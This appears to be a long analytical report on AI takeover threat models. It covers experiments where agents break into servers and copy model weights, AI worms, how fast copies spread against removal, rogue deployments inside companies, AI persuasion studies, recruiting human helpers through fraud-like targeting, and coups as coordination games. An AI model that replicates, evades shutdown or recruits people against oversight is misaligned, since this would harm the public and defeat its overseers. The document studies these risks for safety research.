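A system that managed to rent its hardware would have some advantages over one that stole it, because a cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, and its staff replace broken parts. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes such a system in Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The system contacts a cloud company, moves to hardware outside its developer's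 control, and either pays for the service or runs at the expense of someone who has not noticed.

### From separate skills to working copies

RepliBench divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and continuing to run there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The scoring was generous because it gave a model ten tries at each task and counted one success as a pass. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each try would pass about half the time. The tests measured each skill separately, so they could not show whether a model would complete the whole sequence.

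Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, published a test of the whole sequence in May 2026. They gave an agent one instruction and the address of a server running a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its software to the server, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48. These figures exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part, as the larger model did in 77 of 124. Excluding refusals is reasonable when assessing a system that is trying to replicate, since it would not refuse.

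The commercial models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Opus 4's failures all came after it had broken in. It gained full control of the server every time, but it transferred the weights in only 8 attempts and got a copy working in 2. Installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine is fiddly, but by early 2026 it was no longer much of an obstacle.

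The commercial models installed copies of Qwen, however, not of themselves. Their own weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Air and colleagues accept that a leading system acting on its own would also have to steal or recreate its weights, and might need specialised equipment and far more hardware. They expect these barriers to weaken as small models improve and running them gets cheaper.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In a single demonstration starting from a server in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each one through a different flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In repeated laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, 9 per cent of attempts succeeded at the second step of the chain and 6 per cent at the third.

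The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where the website could reveal them. Each also had suitable chips, and the researchers told the agent where to find the targets. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

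In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. It used a published language model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and it ran the model on machines it had already taken over. Infected machines with good chips could run the model for those without, so even a camera or an office computer could be useful to the worm.

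The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from August 2026 that summarises the results, reports that the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations of copies. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them. But the network was built to be vulnerable, and the researchers had not tried to make the worm stealthy. Installing updates, cancelling stolen passwords and separating parts of the network would still interrupt its spread.

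### Copying faster than people can remove the copies

According to Qu and colleagues, a population of AI copies persists if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *s* a day and is removed at an average rate of *r* a day. Starting from *N* copies, the expected number after *t* days is *N* × e^((*s* − *r*)*t*). If *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, the population doubles about every week. If defenders raise *r* to 0.3, it halves about every week, and a population of a thousand takes about ten weeks to shrink to one. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, but they have to keep removing copies for a long time to eliminate the population.

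Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they compare this with the ten days that a typical company takes to detect an intruder. The comparison leaves out the time needed to find the next suitable server, so it makes replication look harder to stop. The ten-day figure also comes from ordinary intrusions. An owner may notice sooner when somebody else is using chips that cost several dollars an hour, although large file transfers and busy chips are normal at an AI company. The rates of replication and detection would also change over time. Once defenders had identified the flaw that the copies were using, they could fix it on thousands of machines at once, including those the copies had not reached.

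METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. It concluded that agents could probably earn enough money, obtain chips and hide many of the places where they ran, though its authors disagreed about how large the population of agents could become. Several moderate barriers could still stop such a plan together, even if none would alone. When METR published the analysis, nobody had shown a model breaking into a server and copying itself there. The technical steps now look easier than they did in 2024, but the evidence about income and long-term survival has hardly changed.

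METR has since given rogue replication a lower priority, and so have AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a category that does not delay a model's release. A sensible argument for ranking other dangers higher is that a system that escapes loses the best hardware in the world and has to start again with whatever it can rent or steal. A misaligned system that stayed inside an AI company could keep using the company's chips and might influence how its successors were trained. Still, the companies relaxed these rules while measured ability was rising fast. Scores on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, although AISI saw no model try to replicate unprompted.

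METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that such a deployment would not have withstood a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and the models it examined are now two or three generations old.

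### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his prediction that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was extrapolating from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, assuming that later ones might behave the same way with much greater ability.

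Many security specialists were unconvinced that AI agents could take over the entire internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that this would be nearly impossible and very expensive, partly because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. This is a good objection to the claim taken literally. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops when it meets a machine they do not work on.

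Diversity among machines does less to stop an attacker that can invent a new attack for each one, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on a mixture of Windows, Linux and smaller connected devices. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel pointed out that a swarm could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 supports only the part of the prediction about damage, because most of the affected machines were working again within days. A persistent botnet would have to keep control of machines while their owners tried to recover them.

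Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and Amodei gave few details. Controlling every connected machine would be much harder than controlling enough of them that people could not rely on the rest. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the concept and reality. His complaint is fair, since nobody has published a convincing account of all the steps, but it gives more reason to doubt Amodei's date than to think the steps are impossible.

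The cost of compute is a more concrete objection. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said ordinary botnets cost little to keep going, whereas an AI swarm needs models and chips. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the smartest current models need "massive data centers just to run them" and that little of the world's hardware could host them.

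Thickstun is right that suitable hardware is scarce, but the remark about data centres probably overstates how much one copy needs. Companies build enormous data centres to train models and to serve millions of customers at once. A single copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on two servers. Thickstun also said a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that the smartest models could replicate on other systems. By September there was such evidence for small models, but not for the smartest ones.

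The objection about cost is strongest against a swarm that rents its compute. At the prices above, even a few thousand copies of a very large model would cost more than a billion dollars a year. A swarm that steals its compute pays nothing for each new machine, as Guan and colleagues emphasise, but it depends on a limited supply of servers that their owners value highly. A swarm could also run a small, cheap model on most machines and keep the expensive one for difficult decisions. That would cut the cost and leave fewer important machines for defenders to find.

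Lee also told Sabin that people have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because they could cut off attackers' access to models or compute. A company that sells access to a model can monitor what customers do with it and close their accounts. Attackers who use a published model avoid this but have to pay for compute. However, a company has to notice an attack before it can respond, and OpenAI needed weeks to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though they were using its models. A worm that runs a published model on stolen machines avoids both limits, since it doesn't need a model company or have to pay for compute. So far this has worked only with models well behind the leading ones, on networks built to be vulnerable.

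Other critics, including Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the Hugging Face attack on lax security. If they are right, the incident is weaker evidence about whether future agents would try to take over anything. It provides little evidence either way about whether they could, since running code on somebody else's servers is much easier than keeping copies of a leading model running on them.

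Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027. Since the essay appeared, OpenAI's newest models have taken over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, which makes the hacking part of the prediction more plausible. The part about persistence has gained much less support. A swarm that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by bringing down power grids, cloud companies or payment systems would lose some of its own servers and income, and it would give every government a reason to disconnect its remaining servers.

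## How far can AI persuade people, and what limits it?

In text conversations, AI systems now persuade people better than champion debaters or professional fundraisers. A chat of about ten minutes typically moves a person's stated opinion on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the change fades within months, and an assistant that covertly tried to shift users' opinions during eight weeks of everyday use had only about a tenth of the effect. For a system trying to gain control, getting people to take serious risks for it matters more than changing their opinions, but there is much less evidence on whether AI can do that.

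### Opinions, favours and followings

"Persuasion" covers several tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the others. An advertising campaign slightly shifts the opinions of many people. A fraudster gets one person to do something costly. A political or religious leader holds a following together for years despite its members' doubts and rival appeals.

An AI system might not need to change public opinion if nobody knew what it was doing. If it were discovered, even a small shift in opinion could help it, for example by delaying a decision to switch it off. Most routes to control would also require a few people to take serious personal risks. An engineer could give the system access to a protected network, and somebody with a passport could open bank accounts for it. The system would need a following if it relied on many people to keep helping after the authorities told them to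 stop. Soldiers and officials are harder still to win over, because they answer to superiors and colleagues.

Researchers know most about AI's effect on opinions, partly because it would be unethical to persuade people to do things that would ruin them. Studies usually report a persuasion effect, which is the average change in stated attitude, in percentage points, compared with people who did not receive the message. An effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, not that one person in ten changed sides.

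### What one conversation can do

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Three rounds of conversation reduced their belief by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that facts did little to change such beliefs.

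In a much larger later study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had them discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, had an effect of 11.8 points. A 200-word message written by the same kind of model moved people much less than a conversation did. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

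Elections are a harder test, because voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on persuasion in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Roughly 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country. Canadians and Poles who had favoured the other candidate moved about 10 points towards the one the model argued for. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters moved less than 2 points towards Donald Trump. Around a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

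Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, as Lin and colleagues point out. But they were much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, which suggests that AI is less able to persuade people who have already made up their minds. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, Argyle judged the models to be very good at persuasion but probably not superhuman.

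### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also tested why some models persuaded better than others. They gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

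Training made a large difference too. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its best model would therefore do little to stop someone willing to train a smaller one.

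Size itself added less. By Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate, training a model with ten times as much compute would add about 1.6 points.

Personal tailoring, a major public worry, added only 0.4 points on average in the same study. The best-known evidence that tailoring works has weakened. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some debaters personal details about their opponents, such as age and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but in September 2026 an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because a recalculation had put the difference just outside the usual threshold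 for statistical significance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

These experiments mostly gave the model a few demographic facts or a short statement of opinion. An assistant that has read somebody's email for a year has far more information, including what that person fears and whom they trust. The results are good evidence against the effectiveness of the tailoring that campaigns do with voter files, but little evidence about an assistant with that much private information.

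### The cost in accuracy

The models that made the most claims in a conversation also made more mistakes. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

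The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people change their minds. In the study, a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than an ordinary fact-heavy model. Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

AI may be nearly as persuasive when it argues for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size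 between the two effects was not statistically significant. People rated the misleading model as more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

A single instruction to use only accurate information cut the misleading effect by about two thirds. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories. Such instructions and refusals are useful for stopping human propagandists but, like the safeguards against hacking, they may not restrain a misaligned system.

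Telling a model to manipulate people does not reliably make it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini that was told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but no such instructions. The tactics appeared in 30 per cent of the first version's replies and 9 per cent of the second's, yet the two were about equally effective on public policy. The first version did better on some measures in the finance and health experiments. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from one topic or country may not apply to another.

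### Against the best human persuaders

The strongest evidence on how AI compares with people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

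| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but they still lost. None of the 318 separate estimates of individual human persuaders' performance was reliably higher than the AI's.

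The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Unrestricted, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, and it then did as well as the coached debaters. So its advantage seems to come from producing relevant material very fast, rather than from a deeper understanding of how to change someone's mind.

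How fast people read limits how much an AI can tell them. At 294 words a reply and six or seven replies, the AI's side of a conversation is about 1,900 words. Reading that takes roughly eight minutes, and the median conversation lasted 14, so an AI that wrote faster would gain little. Speech would convey even less in the same time, because people listen more slowly than they read. A human who is physically present also has advantages that nobody tested here.

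When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From one conversation to a whole country

Persuasion can have a large effect on the people it reaches and still barely change average opinion. Suppose a persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points, 5 per cent of the public has one, and a third of the effect remains after a month. Average opinion would then have moved by 10 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.17 points, which the campaign would struggle to detect in an opinion poll.

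Repeated conversations would have a larger effect. If the same 5 per cent of the public had a fresh conversation every month, and each one moved them a full 10 points, two thirds of which wore off before the next, the total just after each conversation would approach 10 + 3.3 + 1.1 and so on, or 15 points. That is still only 0.75 points averaged across the public. The same sum for daily conversations gives more than 250 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't simply add up. People get closer to the end of the scale, where they can't move much further, and they grow tired of the subject.

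Controlling a popular assistant would help an AI system persuade people mainly by giving it reach, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to an assistant every week. The difficulty is raising the subject. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same topic.

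The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a change of about 21 percentage points in the vote if the policy had been on a ballot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point, and this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The covert effect is about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The table compares it with the earlier example, assuming half the public uses the assistant.

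| Scenario | Share of public reached | Average effect on them (points) | Change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| The same, a month later | 5% | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| One open conversation every month, after many months | 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| Covert persuasion by an everyday assistant | 50% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The covert assistant has a larger total effect than a single round of conversations, even though its effect on each person is much smaller. A shift of 0.6 points could decide a very close election, but it would not make a country accept rule by an AI system.

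Covert persuasion worked poorly for two reasons. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were short, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. People with more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often but did not change their minds more, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building over time.

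Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could do more. They told their assistant to be subtle, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. Participants also knew they were in a study. But the researchers paid people to use the assistant and picked an issue on which people hold weak opinions, so a real attempt to change votes in a heated election might achieve even less.

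### Competition and distrust

In most of these experiments, nobody argues the other side. Outside the experiments, people also hear from friends, newspapers, opposing campaigns and, increasingly, other AI systems. In the conspiracy study's main experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims from the first lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. An opponent with equally good AI could therefore undo much of what a persuasive system achieved, if it knew which people to talk to and they agreed to listen. A persuasive system would face less competition if it were the only adviser someone consulted.

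Cost does little to limit AI persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. But it found traditional methods much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertisements but can't make more people talk to a chatbot. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues on similar grounds that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results soon, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

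Knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to give people little protection against persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still did (Nature Asia, 2025). Suspicion about motives may protect people more. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users of the covert assistant were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. No experiment has tested how people respond when they believe that an AI is seeking power for itself, which is the case that matters here. They would probably be much warier of such an AI than of a chatbot discussing housing policy.

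People may also accept an AI's argument without accepting its authority. *Synthetic political actors* compares several candidates who promised to let an AI make or shape their decisions. A British candidate called AI Steve won 179 votes, and VIC, an AI that ran for mayor through a human stand-in, won 327. The exception is Japan's Team Mirai, which won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026. The party grew out of a campaign that used an AI to answer voters' questions, but it has human leaders, and its voters were choosing politicians who use AI rather than an AI that would govern through them.

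### From opinion to action

People who change their stated views do not necessarily act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change behaviour, using 14,779 British adults. After a conversation with an AI, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website, using their own name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

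In these conversations, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but did the least to get people to sign the petition, though it still increased signing. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An AI system looking for helpers could therefore skip converting opponents and look for people who already sympathise with its aims.

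The results for donations were similar. In the contest with professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a fundraiser. When participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The experiments show that AI can persuade people to accept a small inconvenience, such as spending a minute signing a petition or losing a pound. These results are not a sound basis for predicting whether AI could persuade an employee to disable a security system and risk prison. The best evidence on that question comes from fraud.

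### What fraud shows

Fraud shows that strangers can talk people into ruinous decisions over the internet. In 2024, Americans reported losing more than $6.5 billion to investment fraud, according to the FBI. In many of these cases, the criminal spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before mentioning an investment.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) used 145 insider accounts to examine how much of this work AI could do. It found that about 87 per cent of the workforce handles the early conversations, which are repetitive and scripted. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate and polish messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. One reason is that the victims of human trafficking who do much of the work still cost less than AI. The gangs also keep the final stage, when the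 victim hands over the money, for their most experienced people.

The same researchers then tested whether an AI could build the necessary trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one a person and the other an AI pretending to be one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 10 of the 22 did so for the AI and about 4 for the human. The volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". They also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human.

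The study had 22 participants, so its exact figures mean little, and the human partners had only six hours of training. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than emptying a savings account. But the result does suggest that AI can build trust, the slow part of the job, at least as well as a beginner, and an AI can do this with thousands of people at once.

A fraudster who approaches many people needs to persuade only a few of them. Romance scammers drop people who doubt them or have no money, and spend their time on the rest. Suppose only one person in a thousand would do something seriously risky for an AI. A system that approached 20,000 people would find about 20 of them. The other 19,980 would refuse, and if one in a hundred of those told somebody, there would be about 200 reports. A system that needed to stay hidden would have to select its targets carefully or ask for things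 that seem innocent.

Selection helps much less when the system needs a particular person, such as the head of security at an AI company. Impersonating someone that person trusts may then work better than persuasion. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues, including the chief financial officer. He thought he was doing his job, so the criminals didn't have to change his opinion. A rule that large payments need confirmation through a separate channel would have stopped this fraud, and similar rules protect many other sensitive decisions when people follow them.

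### Companions and long private conversations

People who use AI companions come closest to being an AI's following. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws together research on how users become attached. A companion that never judges and always responds warmly encourages people to tell it more about themselves, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it. Unlike the systems in the political experiments, a companion has an audience that chooses to come back every day and wants to talk.

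Attachment of this kind has already influenced a decision about whether to keep a model running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot. Some users said they had lost a friend, and after many protested, the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from the chatbot in February 2026, despite further protests. There is no sign that the model organised the protests. A system trying to avoid being switched off might find people willing to defend it, but in this case they only delayed the model's retirement by about six months.

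In a few cases, long private conversations with chatbots have accompanied much more serious acts. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika chatbot, whose replies encouraged him when he described his plan. Chail was mentally ill and did not get the idea from the chatbot. The case fits the petition experiments, in which AI was better at getting people to act on existing aims than at giving them new ones.

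Nobody has shown that an AI can hold together a group of people who know each other and face real pressure to leave. It could give each member constant private attention, which no human leader can do. But if it told each member what they wanted to hear, it would eventually contradict itself, and members could find out by talking to each other. It could work through a human leader to avoid appearing in person, but then it would depend on that leader's loyalty. Human movements also offer their members friendship, status and often a salary. An AI with money could supply some of this, but doing so would leave records.

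### Is superhuman persuasion possible?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means better than the best people at the same task, AI is already superhuman in short text conversations about policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a far stronger ability, to "reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation". The contest used the kind of questions asked in opinion polls, whereas "any viewpoint" would include the view that people should hand over their savings or betray their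 employer.

There are serious arguments that AI could get much closer to this. An AI system could practise on millions of people and measure the result each time, which no human persuader has been able to do. A small amount of such training already improved the weaker models noticeably. An AI system can also influence people without arguing, because they increasingly rely on it to find and summarise information. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system would rarely need to lie, since it could emphasise some evidence and leave out the rest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, shopping assistants instructed to promote sponsored books wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the alternatives, and included more doubts and warnings about the alternatives. A customer who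 reads only the assistant's summary has little chance of noticing the bias.

The best argument on the other side is in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier maintains that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. People check what they hear against what they already know, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. They do this most carefully when a mistake would hurt them. On Mercier's account, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and when they seem to succeed, they usually match what people already wanted to believe. He also argues that most of the strange beliefs people hold make little difference to how they live.

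Some of the recent evidence supports him. The models that raised belief in conspiracy theories had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public. AI persuaders also still do better when they argue for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), they persuaded people in 81 per cent of conversations when they argued for the correct answer to a question and in 71 per cent when they argued for a wrong one. The gap was larger among people who had been more confident in their own answer.

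But the same study gives reason to doubt how far this protection extends. Human persuaders succeeded 59 per cent of the time when arguing for correct answers and only 34 per cent when arguing for wrong ones, so people resisted wrong answers far better when a human argued for them than when an AI did. In the contest with debaters, people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Checking claims against what one already knows works badly when a fluent opponent makes dozens of them in 15 minutes on an unfamiliar subject.

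Fraud is also a problem for Mercier's view, because its victims are making decisions that matter deeply to them. He can fairly reply that nearly everyone who receives a fraudulent message ignores it. That reply is close to decisive for elections, which depend on the average person. It is less reassuring about a system that needs only a handful of helpers and can keep trying after thousands of refusals. Such a system needs to find people who are lonely, greedy or already sympathetic before someone else it approaches reports it.

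## Could an AI take over a government, army or company against its members' will?

Institutions are hard to seize because people obey an order only while they expect others to obey it too. About half of all open coup attempts since 1950 have failed, even though the plotters already held positions inside the state. An AI system would start without such a position and, in most countries, without the legal right to own anything or sign a contract. Its chances would improve as institutions gave more of their work to AI, because fewer people would be able to refuse its orders.

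### Why coups depend on expectations

A president cannot physically force a hundred thousand soldiers to obey. Each soldier obeys partly because the others do, which makes disobeying alone dangerous. During a coup, every officer has to guess for a few hours or days whom the others will follow.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this guess in *Seizing Power* (2014). He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they think everyone else will choose. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among generals, which the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had joined or resisted coups. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review, reports that most said their political views had little to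 do with the side they took. They backed whoever they expected to win, partly out of responsibility for their own soldiers.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose an officer values joining a winning coup at 1 and a losing one at −10, because losing means prison or death. Staying out of a winning coup is worth −1, and staying loyal to a government that survives is worth 0. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) and staying out is worth −*p*. Joining is better only if *p* is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. The plotters can therefore recruit an officer who disapproves of the coup, but only if the officer believes it is very likely to succeed.

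This is why plotters try to seize the television station early. "You make a broadcast which says, we have already succeeded," Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. High rank helps for the same reason, since a general who claims to have the army's support is easier to believe than a captain. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but his side spread the message that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack on parliament.

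Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody important could support it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds an awkward case from Singh's own research on Ghana, where plotters controlled the message in 1967 but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. So some people will resist even a coup that appears to be winning, which makes a plotter's task harder than the simple game suggests.

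### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), the standard source for coup figures, counts 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. It defines a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. A later count from the same data, in *Coups and Regimes*, has 491 attempts and a success rate of 49.9 per cent. Powell and Thyne still update the data, and in August 2026 they announced substantial revisions.

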